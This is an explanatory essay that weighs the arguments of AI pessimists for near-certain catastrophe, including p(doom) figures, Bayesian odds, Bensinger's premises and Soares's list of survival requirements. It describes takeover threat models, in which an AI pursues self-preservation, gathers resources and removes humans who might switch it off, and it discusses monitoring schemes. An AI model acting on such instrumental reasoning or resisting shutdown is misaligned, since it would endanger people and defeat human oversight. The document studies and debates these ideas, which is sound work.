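# How AI pessimists justify near-certainty of catastrophe

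## What a ninety percent chance of doom means, and who claims it

Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could one day bring about a catastrophe for humanity. A much smaller group thinks it almost certainly will. They expect companies or governments to build machines far more capable than any person and then to lose control of them, and they put the chance that this ends in extinction or something close to it above ninety percent. For comparison, the middle answer in a December 2024 survey of researchers was 10 percent, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

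Most of this smaller group work at or have close ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it and has been warning about advanced AI for two decades. Nate Soares left Google in 2014 to join and is now its president. In 2025 the two published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, summarizes the book's argument in two steps: today's methods would give a superintelligent AI goals that nobody chose, and such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone.

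Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work, including strategy and science. Nobody has built such a system. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. This is hard because engineers train a modern system, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it directly. The scoring relies on human judges, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in 2023 that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes his statement with those of ten other researchers.

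### What the numbers count

In this debate, doom means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. In the second case, people might survive while machines make every important decision. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to doom. The term developed on LessWrong, an online forum, and newspapers took it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

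Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)* that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, will score a prediction only if it has an objective measure and a deadline. Most p(doom) figures lack at least one of these. Paul Christiano, who invented the training method behind most chatbots, is unusually careful, and in 2023 he gave two numbers. He put a 20 percent chance on most humans dying within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 percent chance on humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period. Either could be called his p(doom), though the second is more than twice the first.

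The deadline attached to a doom estimate can change when other people repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"*. About a week later Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few lines later restated the figure as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030, which shortened the period from ten years to four.

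Whether an estimate is conditional matters even more. A conditional estimate gives the chance of doom if somebody builds superintelligence. An unconditional one also counts the possibility that nobody does, so it is lower. The title of the MIRI book makes a conditional claim. A reader could accept it and still put the overall chance of doom at 50 percent, if they thought governments had an even chance of banning the technology in time. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* lists both kinds of estimate from Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher. In 2023 he thought it 80 percent likely that humanity would not survive the next 50 years, and more than 90 percent likely without a major international effort to regulate AI.

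Definitions of doom also differ in the causes they include. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* uses the term broadly, to cover both terrorists using AI to design a virus and machines escaping human control, while Soares does not count the terrorist case.

### Who is above ninety percent

Soares gave his best-known figure in July 2022, when he wrote that ruin from advanced AI was more than 90 percent likely "in our lifetimes". The figure covered only misalignment. Misuse looked to him like a much more manageable risk if humanity got past the other problems. He said the figure was unconditional, meaning it already allowed for the chance that humanity somehow avoids the alignment problem altogether. A year earlier he had put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 77 percent. The AI Impacts table, last edited in December 2023, still lists that older number as his most recent.

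Lists of p(doom) values usually put Yudkowsky at "above 95 percent", often with no date. His own statements are vaguer and, where he has used a number, higher. In a 2022 post, which Lawfare quoted in its discussion of the book, he called survival "unattainable". AI Impacts interpreted another of his essays from that year as a probability of about 1. The closest to a direct figure is in a September 2025 New York Times profile, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Its writer recalled that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the writer's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, once credited Yudkowsky with 99.999 percent, but the book's website rejects that figure as "an insane degree of confidence".

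Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has gone further than either of them. Tangermann's *Researcher Estimates 99.9 Percent Chance AI Will Destroy Humankind* reports his estimate for the next 100 years, taken from a 2024 podcast; some lists give 99.999999 percent. In the remarks Tangermann quotes, Yampolskiy justifies his estimate by arguing that more spending on safety gets a system closer to perfect but never all the way, and that a system making a billion decisions a second for a century will still cause a problem. Such a system would make roughly three billion billion decisions. If one in a billion billion went fatally wrong, there would be about three fatal errors on average. The argument holds only if a single error is enough to kill everyone, and if the error rate does not keep falling as engineers learn.

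| Who and when | Figure | Event | Time limit and conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2021 | 77% | Existential catastrophe from advanced, planning AI | By 2070 | AI Impacts |
| Soares, July 2022 | Above 90% | Ruin through misaligned AI, misuse left out | "In our lifetimes"; unconditional | His own essay |
| Soares, October 2026 | Above 50% | Humans no longer around | Within ten years | Gioino |
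| Yudkowsky, 2022 | About 100% | AI "killing literally everyone" | None listed | AI Impacts |
| Yudkowsky, published 2025 | 99.5% | AI kills the reporter he is speaking to | None given | Center for Genetics and Society |
| Yampolskiy, 2024 | 99.9% | AI wipes out humanity | Within 100 years | Tangermann |
| Critch, 2023 | 80% | Humanity does not survive | 50 years; above 90% without major international regulation | AI Impacts |
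| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Above 80% | "p(doom)", undefined | None given | If Anyone Builds It |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Future "irreversibly messed up" | Within ten years of powerful AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | The New Republic |

Several of these figures are old. Hendrycks's dates from 2023, when he said it had been about 20 percent two years before, so it may have changed since. Yampolskiy's appeared in the headline of a June 2026 VladTV interview, *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*. In an October 2026 interview, Soares said it looked "more than 50%" likely that we do not have a decade. That is consistent with a 90 percent chance of catastrophe within a lifetime, because it covers a shorter period. He also said he did not think the outcome inevitable, and compared his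 confidence to being sure that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game without knowing which piece will give checkmate.

### The argument reaches the public

Until the autumn of 2026, these figures circulated mostly among specialists. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and posted that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios counted over 110 million views within days. Hubinger publicly agreed with him, gave his own figure, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, shared a letter in which more than 1,000 research staff at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace the technology.

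Both men were talking about future systems. Hubinger wrote in a follow-up that current models pose a "low" risk and that he fears a superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself (International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*). Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now".

Reactions were divided. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, the heads of rival AI companies agreed within days that development should slow down, while President Trump said a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the country needed and China dismissed the American executives' worries as fearmongering. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations,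 said she was shocked, and wondered whether some of the messaging was marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public.

The argument was still going in November. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander traded open letters, including Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker followed with a long essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Eli Lifland, a forecaster, wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Christiano, by then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told a lecture audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Both remarks are in The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Christiano's remark does not necessarily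 imply a p(doom) above one half, because a cause with a 30 percent chance can be the most likely if every other cause has a lower chance.

Most of the figures that alarmed people in September ran from 10 to 25 percent. A pessimist who is nearly certain of catastrophe would call them low, but even much smaller chances are enough to justify a large effort. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he calculates that cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of one percentage point saves more than eight million lives in expectation. Soares complained in 2022 that people kept mistaking his argument for this kind, which multiplies a small chance by an enormous harm, when he was claiming that ruin is the likely outcome.

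### From ten percent to ninety

None of these figures comes from a tested model, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. The figures are credences, which are numbers for how strongly a person believes something. Percentages are misleading for strong beliefs because 90 and 99 look close together. Odds show the difference better. A credence of 50 percent is odds of 1:1, one chance for and one against. Ninety percent is 9:1, 95 percent is 19:1, 99 percent is 99:1, and Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent is 999:1.

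Odds also make it easy to work out how far a piece of evidence should move somebody. The rule is Bayes' rule, in its odds form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose you wake up thinking there is a one in five chance that it rained overnight, or odds of 1:4. You see that the street is wet. Rain would leave it wet nine times in ten, and on a dry night the street-cleaning truck leaves it wet one time in ten, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The new odds are 9:4, or about 69 percent. Then you notice that the garden table, which the truck cannot reach, is also wet. If dew wets the table on one dry night in ten and rain wets it nine times in ten, the odds are multiplied by 9 again, to 81:4, or about 95 percent. If you had instead looked at the next street on the truck's route,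 you would have learned almost nothing, because a truck that wet one street would have wet the other too.

Each step towards certainty therefore takes more evidence than its size in percentage points suggests. Going from 50 percent to 90 takes evidence 9 times likelier in a world headed for doom than in one that is not. Going from 90 to 99, about a quarter of the distance in points, takes a ratio of 11. A person at 10 percent, or odds of 1:9, needs a ratio of 81 to get to 90 percent and about 9,000 to reach Yampolskiy's figure. Hubinger and Soares differ partly because they were answering different questions, one about all humans dying within ten years and the other about ruin within a lifetime, but this seems unlikely to account for a factor of 81.

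The rule's result also depends on the old odds. Two people can agree about every piece of evidence and still end up far apart if one started at 1:9 and the other at 9:1. Soares's account of his confidence relies heavily on the starting point. He holds that ruin is the default and that survival needs a special explanation.

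## The claim that doom is the default until a plan works

Pessimists who put the chance of catastrophe above ninety percent think ruin is the default even when capable people try hard to avoid it, unless somebody first makes a discovery that has so far escaped everyone. Staff at MIRI describe extinction as "the default outcome" if governments do not halt development, and the institute's research leaders would put its probability at "upward of 90%". Many people with fairly low estimates also accept that doom is the default, but only in the weaker sense of what happens if nobody acts to prevent it. They agree that a superintelligence would probably do terrible things if its makers never tried to align it, but they expect its makers to try.

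### Bensinger's premises

In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether anyone had written this case down as an explicit argument, with premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried to write one. He warned that he spoke only for himself, and that people come to expect ruin by adding up many pieces of evidence rather than by deduction, with different pieces persuading different people.

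His argument concerns what he calls STEM-level AGI: artificial general intelligence that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people can. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, though he expects such systems to leave human scientists behind almost at once. An "early" system is one that somebody builds within five years of the moment when a developer first realises, correctly, that it could have a working one within a year. Slightly shortened, the premises are:

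1. (Instrumental pressures) As a strong default, an AGI that understands its situation and does not value human survival as an end will want to kill everyone if it can.
2. (Value loading) As a strong default, AGIs will not value human survival as an end.
3. (High early capabilities) As a strong default, developers will scale early AGIs up until they understand their situation and could kill everyone if they wanted to.
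4. (Conditional ruin) If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to arrive before STEM-level AGI, then premises 1 to 3 make it very likely that early AGI will kill everyone.
5. (Inadequacy) Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to arrive in time.

He concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone. An alignment breakthrough would end all three strong defaults, and the third would also end if governments found a way to coordinate.

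An instrumental pressure is a reason to do something because it helps with almost any goal. Staying switched on, gathering resources and stopping rivals help whether the goal is proving theorems or making paperclips. People use up resources and might build a competing AI. Bensinger therefore argues that an AI with most goals that give no weight to people would have reason to get rid of them if it had an easy and reliable way to do so. When he says an AI "wants" something, he means only that it steers towards certain outcomes, as a chess program does, and not that it has feelings.

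This first premise about the default combines a weak claim, that careless developers will end up with dangerous systems, with a strong one, that even the most careful developers in the world will too if they build something powerful enough to be worth having. For Bensinger, that means powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal AI. His evidence includes the failure of MIRI's own researchers to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people switch it off without also trying to get itself switched off.

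In the second premise, how likely developers are to fail by default depends on what they attempt. Bensinger thinks a system will almost certainly not share human values if its developers don't try to instil them, and that giving one of the first systems all of our core values is close to impossible. But the premise requires only that developers fail to instil enough concern for people to prevent a catastrophe. He calls instilling that much "substantially difficult", though he thinks people could in principle make a mind with more or less any properties they liked.

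The third default is that even if the first company to build AGI is careful, a later one will not be. Rivals matched GPT-3 and ChatGPT in less than ten years, and many developers think alignment is silly. Bensinger doubts that having many AGIs at once would make people much safer, because AIs that do not care about people would have no reason to protect them from other AIs.

A reader could accept the strong defaults in Bensinger's first three premises and still reject the fourth, which says that together they make ruin very likely. Bensinger foresees this objection and says he could either switch to a probabilistic argument or stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make premise 4 true. But the stipulation makes the first three premises harder to believe. Suppose premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 each have a 95 percent chance of being true, given the earlier ones. Then the chance that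 all four are true is about 81 percent. To raise it above 90 percent, each would need a chance of a little over 97 percent. Bensinger can fairly reply that a false premise does not guarantee survival, since a breakthrough might come but be too small. Still, "strong default" has to mean something near certainty if this argument is to be the main support for near-certainty of catastrophe, and the premises contain no numbers.

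### Why bad outcomes might be the usual kind

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023), Bensinger gives a reason for the first two premises. He imagines all possible plans for achieving some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as running a working copy of a human brain at high speed on a computer. If one of the plans that would succeed were chosen at random and carried out, he thinks everyone would very probably die. Plans that succeed at something so hard tend to involve gathering as many resources as possible and removing whatever might get in the way, and neither requires malice.

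Bensinger claims that current methods are on track to produce something more like a random plan than like the plan a civilization of brilliant humans would come up with, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. The concession matters because the thought experiment is persuasive because of the plan's randomness, and real AI systems are not random plans. Developers discard systems that behave badly in training and testing, so the remaining ones are a filtered sample. Bensinger replies that this filter works only on behaviour, in settings the developers thought to try, and that novel science takes a system well outside those settings. Whether such a filter removes most of the lethal possibilities or hardly any is an open question that the thought experiment cannot settle.

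### The book's thesis and the ice cube

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Their main support is an analogy with how evolution shaped human tastes.

The sentence is conditional, so it does not predict that anyone will build such a system. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, finds three separate claims in the book: superintelligence built with modern methods kills everyone, humanity may plausibly build it that way, and we should take dramatic action to stop until better methods exist. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the first as an easy call, but do not say the same about whether it will happen soon. Harms calls the position "conditional doom,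 but also conditional hope", because people can still choose not to build superintelligence.

The words about current techniques also limit the claim, though it is hard to say by how much. Read narrowly, they cover only the training methods that companies use now, but they could also cover the improvements those companies already intend to make. Only the broad reading would alarm a company with a safety plan, and it is much harder to defend because it implies that methods nobody has tried will fail.

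According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. In one of the book's examples, anybody can predict that an ice cube in hot water will have melted in ten minutes, but nobody can predict where a particular molecule will be. They consider a superintelligence's strange goals and its method of killing us hard calls, and our deaths an easy one.

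The ice melts because heat keeps shuffling the molecules, and almost none of the arrangements they could reach at that temperature include an ice cube. The comparison applies to AI if nearly all the goals a superintelligence might have are fatal to us, and if training picks among those goals about as blindly as heat shuffles molecules. *The problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject on MIRI's website, defends the first condition. It also rightly warns that it is a fallacy to infer from "we don't know the specifics" that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones. The second condition is more doubtful. If the glass were in a freezer, we could easily predict that the ice would last, though the molecules would be just as hard to track. Alignment researchers are trying to change the likely outcome for AI in a similar way. The ice cube comparison therefore shows how someone could be sure of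 an outcome without knowing how it will happen, but it cannot show that doom is such an outcome, because that depends on whether anyone has a method that works.

### From no plan to probable death

Pessimists argue that most of the superintelligences current training could produce would kill everyone, so we survive only if somebody steers training towards one of the exceptions. They say nobody has a method for doing this whose safety argument holds up, even assuming every part performs as its designers intend. A method that fails under these ideal conditions is unlikely to do better inside a company with deadlines and rivals. They conclude that if somebody builds a superintelligence before a better method exists, we will probably die.

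A gap in the argument for a plan does not prove that the plan would fail. Suppose that a company, instead of building one superintelligence, ran a large society of roughly human-level AIs that check one another's work. Nobody can show that such a society would remain stable or never turn on people. A reasonable person might still give it a three in ten chance of working, which would lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, if the company followed the plan, to 70 percent.

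Besides pointing out that the plan is unproven, pessimists can give specific reasons to think it would fail. A million human-level AIs might behave very differently from one. They might build a superintelligence they could not control, as humans seem to be doing, and a company in a race might skip the checks the plan relies on. These reasons are a much better basis for a high probability of doom than the fact that the plan is incomplete.

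People have also made things work without a theory of how they worked. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. But if Jenner had been wrong, even about a hundred patients, doctors would have learned from the mistake. The pessimists think a failure with superintelligence would leave no one alive to learn from it.

### What a failed search shows

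Harms also justifies his pessimism by saying that he, Yudkowsky and Soares reached it after many years of looking for solutions and "coming up empty-handed". Soares has similarly said that alignment looks hard to him mainly because he has worked on it. But Harms thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake, because nobody should become extremely confident about a wild and controversial topic from a single book.

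If you search a small, well-lit room for your keys and do not find them, they are probably somewhere else. If you walk through a warehouse with a torch for ten minutes, you have learned very little. The odds form of Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. Let q be the chance that the search would have turned up a workable solution, supposing there was one that people could find at this stage. If there was none, the search was bound to fail. If there was one, it would still have failed with probability 1 − q. So the failure supports the view that there was none, with a strength of

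likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − q)

For this evidence alone to move someone from even odds to 90 percent, q, the searchers' chance of finding a solution, would have to be 8/9, or about 89 percent. If q were only 50 percent, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and even odds would rise to 67 percent.

To succeed, the searchers had to come across a solution and recognise it. MIRI is a small institute, and it was looking for a mathematically exact shutdown formula. Its failure is better evidence about exact formulas than about the messier, experimental methods that AI companies use. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares claim in the book's online material that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. If they are correct, q must be low. For example, if the searchers had a 60 percent chance of coming across a good idea and a 30 percent chance of recognising it, q is 18 percent.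 The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, which moves even odds to 55 percent.

The more seriously one takes the claim that people cannot recognise a good plan, the less the years of failed search count as evidence that none exists. Pessimists could drop that evidence and still keep their conclusion, because a good plan that nobody recognises will not save anyone unless a company happens to pick it from among the bad ones. Yudkowsky reasons similarly when he says that people on online forums cannot tell whether he or Christiano is right, and calls this "another sign of doom".

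The pessimists could also say that spotting a bad plan is easier than confirming that a plan is good, just as mathematicians can often find the flaw in a proof they could never have written. This would make the failure to find a working plan more informative for people who can see the flaws themselves, while everyone else has to decide how far to trust the people who report them.

### The challenge to publish

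Outsiders could better judge the search for a working plan if everyone's plans were public. In 2022 OpenAI published its approach to alignment, which was to use relatively unaligned AI to help align AI. Rob Bensinger then wrote up a challenge from Yudkowsky, endorsed by Soares, that asked Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans too, with the sensitive parts left vague if necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's approach but praised the company for stating it. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had a plan, even a secret one.

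Bensinger said that writing a plan forces a project to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice if two of them conflict. A promise to be especially careful once the project had built AGI would not count as a plan. Some readers thought he should have shown the companies a draft first, and one said they would be very surprised if either company had done very little strategic thinking. Bensinger replied that people should think less of MIRI if it had guessed wrong.

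Yudkowsky's complaint that the companies will not say what they intend to do is much weaker now, because they have since written a good deal about their plans. In March 2023, Anthropic set out its general views on safety, with different responses depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. That July, OpenAI created a team to build an automated alignment researcher within four years, but disbanded the team in May 2024. Google DeepMind published a long technical paper on its approach in April 2025.

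His doubt about whether the plans are good enough has held up better. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* points out that OpenAI admits its most important methods for steering AI will not scale to superhuman systems. That admission, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacks a plan for superintelligence, are better evidence than Yudkowsky's impression because they come from the people who would have the plan. Yet Hubinger's own estimate is far below the pessimists', so he evidently does not think the lack of a plan alone makes doom nearly certain.

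### Unsolved so far

One objection is that a person can expect the problem to be solved later. Bensinger partly agrees. He would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away, and he thinks there are presumably ways forward that nobody has found yet. He treats doom as the default because AGI may arrive before the alignment work is done. In 2023 he thought AGI could well be 5 or 15 years off, and that the minimum alignment work could easily take longer.

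A crude rule shows how much the length of the race matters. Suppose people have worked on a problem for T years, and there is no reason to think that today falls especially early or late in the period for which it will remain unsolved. The chance that it stays unsolved for at least another t years is then

T / (T + t)

Yudkowsky has worked on this problem for about 20 years. The rule gives an 80 percent chance that it remains unsolved for another 5 years, 57 percent for another 15, and 9 percent for another 200. For the rule to give a 90 percent chance that the problem is still unsolved when superintelligence arrives, superintelligence would have to arrive in a little over two years. The rule also uses no information specific to alignment. Many more people work on it now than did 20 years ago, which should bring a solution closer. So the long record of failure by itself justifies something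 like 90 percent only for a person who thinks very little time is left.

A philosophy blogger who reviewed the book gave researchers a 70 percent chance of solving alignment if ordinary training did not already align AI. Harms replied that researchers would also have to find the solution fast enough, and that companies would have to use it in every AI that matters. If the solution made a system slower or more expensive, a company in a race might leave it out.

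Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI could speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any system able to discover the necessary techniques by itself would already be too smart and too dangerous to trust. Harms adds that people would have to check whatever a weaker system produced, and that checking most of it would not be enough, just as someone who understands 90 percent of a proof cannot conclude that the theorem is probably true. Kraus grants these difficulties but finds it hard to rule out a period in which AI is capable enough to have useful ideas and safe enough not to kill people. To keep their estimate above 90 percent, the pessimists would have to rule out such a period or show that it would be too short to help.

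A commenter on *The problem* thought an AI takeover would be three times less likely if there were three years with near-human AGI before anything obviously superintelligent. That would lower an estimate of 90 percent to 30 percent. The same discussion includes the remark that nobody can be very confident about what happens between now and superintelligence, and that a similar intuition leads MIRI to talk about default outcomes. If so, talking about defaults lets MIRI skip the part of the story that is hardest to predict. Skipping it is harmless if nothing in those years can change the outcome, but the two sides disagree about whether anything can.

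### Who has to prove what

The choice of default also determines who has to produce the evidence. If ruin is the default, optimists have to produce a plan, and pessimists only have to find fault with it. Pessimists have to show why AI is different if the default is that people muddle through, as they have with most new technologies. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) press the pessimists for that evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs, and they say critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They regard Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to a canonical case for doom, and write that a reader would expect a book with that title to be full of evidence.

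The choice of starting probability matters most when the evidence is weak. An observation that is only 1.2 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't moves a person at 90 percent to about 92, and a person at 10 percent to about 12.

Yudkowsky replies that uncertainty does not support optimism. Aryeh Englander told him that he understood the main arguments for risk but not why anyone was so sure of them. Yudkowsky answered that you cannot "milk uncertainty for a chance of good outcomes". If you have a specific theory that a rocket will explode, he argued, being very unsure how rockets work is no reason to expect it to land safely on target. He added that the less we can trust any argument about the future, the more we should expect the solar system to end up in a random arrangement, and almost no random arrangements have humans in them. He said this was an aid to intuition, not a fully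 valid argument.

Englander objected that some people do not accept the rocket comparison. The comparison to a random solar system is also open to dispute, because the future develops out of a present in which eight billion people are alive and in charge. Someone in 1900 who knew nothing about the coming century would have been badly wrong to expect an empty planet in 2000 on the grounds that most arrangements of matter are lifeless. Yudkowsky could reply that nobody in 1900 was about to build a mind more capable than their own. That is a good answer, but it relies on a claim about superintelligence rather than on our ignorance about the future.

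Bensinger's more practical reason for starting out pessimistic is that complex software usually goes wrong in dozens of ways its makers did not expect, and that secure software has nearly always lagged far behind insecure software. This is solid evidence that a first attempt at aligning a superintelligence will have faults, but it leaves open how many of them would be fatal. Banks run on faulty software and mostly keep people's money safe, partly because they get the chance to fix it.

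What someone should have to prove before building a thing is also a separate question from what everyone else should believe about it. A regulator can refuse to license a nuclear reactor because its designers cannot show how it shuts down. She only has to think that it might melt down, not that it probably will. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 10 percent could demand a working alignment plan for the same reason. To justify 90 percent, pessimists need the further claim in Yudkowsky's rocket comparison, that survival is a small target which people will miss unless they know how to aim.

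## The claim that survival needs many things to go right

Soares thinks humanity is unlikely to survive because many separate things would have to go right. He made this argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) after noticing that people often took him to believe the reverse, that catastrophe required a long series of unlikely events. They could not see why he was so sure that all of those events would happen.

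An outcome is conjunctive if many things must all happen for it to occur, and disjunctive if any one of several things is enough. If you need two connecting flights to get to a wedding, getting there is conjunctive because both planes have to run on time, and missing it is disjunctive because one late plane is enough. Soares thinks survival is conjunctive, so any one of several failures would lead to ruin.

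### What has to go right

Soares calls his list a toy model, cruder than what he actually believes. It has three groups of requirements, none of them complete.

Survival depends partly on the state of the world. Someone must be able to use an early AGI to prevent the world's destruction, and the plan must work with a system no more capable than people can realistically align. At least one leading organization has to know of such a plan and accept it. It then needs time to learn how to build AGI, learn how to build a kind it can align, and carry out the plan. Soares thinks this very likely means that one organization is years ahead of everyone else, or that all those able to build AGI are cautious, friendly, and careful not to rush one another. Governments also must not prevent the plan from working by intervening clumsily.

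Technical alignment has to advance far enough that good people could use AI to make things go well. The people working on it must have a central role in the company's AGI development. They must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and their approach must be one that makes progress. Different people must be able to work on the problems in parallel, without too many steps that depend on earlier ones, or the teams will need a great deal of time. They also have to do much of the work before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off from deploying a misaligned one while they finish.

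The leading organizations must function well internally. The first teams with AGI must care about alignment in the right way, which for Soares excludes people who think raising an AI with kindness is enough. Managers must be able to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones, even when experts disagree and deadlines are close. Staff must spot warning signs, and may need high standing in the company before anyone listens. The team must not leak the technology, or split up and take it to rivals. It should also keep its insights to itself, because a bigger lead might give it three years to work out alignment instead of six months.

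That makes fifteen requirements. Soares does not put a probability on any of them, but a list this long could still lead to a high estimate of catastrophe. Suppose each requirement had an 86 percent chance of being met, and meeting one made meeting another no more or less likely. All fifteen would then be met only about 10 percent of the time, so someone fairly hopeful about each one could still expect catastrophe.

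A catastrophe that could happen in several ways can still be unlikely. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five types, according to who intends the killing, which could be a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or no one. They point out that survival requires preventing all five, which is true by definition, and they present these futures as avoidable. If each had an independent 2 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be under 10 percent. For that chance to reach 90 percent, each would need a chance of about 37 percent.

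### Reaching a safe end state

The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related point in his review of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had split AI catastrophe into six steps. Lifland thought this breakdown encourages people to ask whether a particular AI system will disempower humanity. He wanted them to ask instead how the world could reach a state in which nobody ever deploys such a system.

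He compared this to a strategy board game, where good players aim for positions that are fairly sure to win. For AI, a winning position might be one where aligned systems have almost eliminated the chance that anyone creates a dangerous misaligned one. An intermediate position might be one where the major developers have agreed to slow down, weaker AIs watch for dangerous ones, and researchers have time to work.

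The risk of a takeover depends heavily on the number of actors. Suppose a hundred companies each had an independent 1 percent chance of deploying a system that takes over. Someone who considered only one of them would put the chance of safety at 99 percent, but the chance that none of the hundred deployed such a system would be about 37 percent.

The chance of survival also falls over time. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) doubt that people could keep extremely powerful AI under control for thousands of years by detecting and disabling dangerous systems. They think this partly because small risks add up and partly because developers would use any extra margin of safety to build something more powerful. A steady 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe leaves about a 61 percent chance of surviving fifty years, but only 13 percent of surviving two hundred.

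Even solving alignment might not be enough for humanity to survive. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that humanity could survive for a while with a few governments each controlling a superintelligence, but not indefinitely unless those systems found new ways to coordinate.

Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where nobody deploys such systems. But he did not want to estimate the chance of a good future in general, since that would include the misuse of aligned AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland's own estimate in the review was about 35 to 40 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, so thinking in terms of end states did not bring him near 90 percent. This way of thinking also helps the near-certain pessimists less than it might seem to, because Soares's figure is for "our lifetimes". Over fifty years, a 90 percent chance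 of ruin requires a risk of about 4.5 percent every year, which is already very dangerous.

### When the requirements stand or fall together

Multiplying the requirements' probabilities gives the right answer only if the requirements are independent. These are not, because a world that handles one well will probably handle the others better too. The numbers below are invented to show how much this matters.

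Take six requirements, each with a 70 percent chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.7 multiplied by itself six times, or about 12 percent. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the world is competent, in which case each requirement has a 95 percent chance. Otherwise each has a chance of about 64 percent. Every requirement still has a 70 percent chance on average:

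0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.64 ≈ 0.70

In the competent world, though, all six hold about 74 percent of the time, and in the other world about 7 percent of the time. The overall chance of survival is therefore

0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.07 ≈ 0.20

The estimated chance of survival rises from 12 percent to 20 percent, although the chance of meeting each requirement has not changed. The difference grows as requirements are added. With twelve instead of six, the estimate is about 1 percent if the requirements are independent and about 11 percent if they share a common cause.

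Soares had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, in which splitting an event into many steps makes it look improbable, and he acknowledged that he could be accused of committing it in his argument about survival. He conceded that the requirements for survival are correlated. He wrote that adding problems to the list can never push the chance of survival below the chance that he is "simply wrong about humanity's (future) competence".

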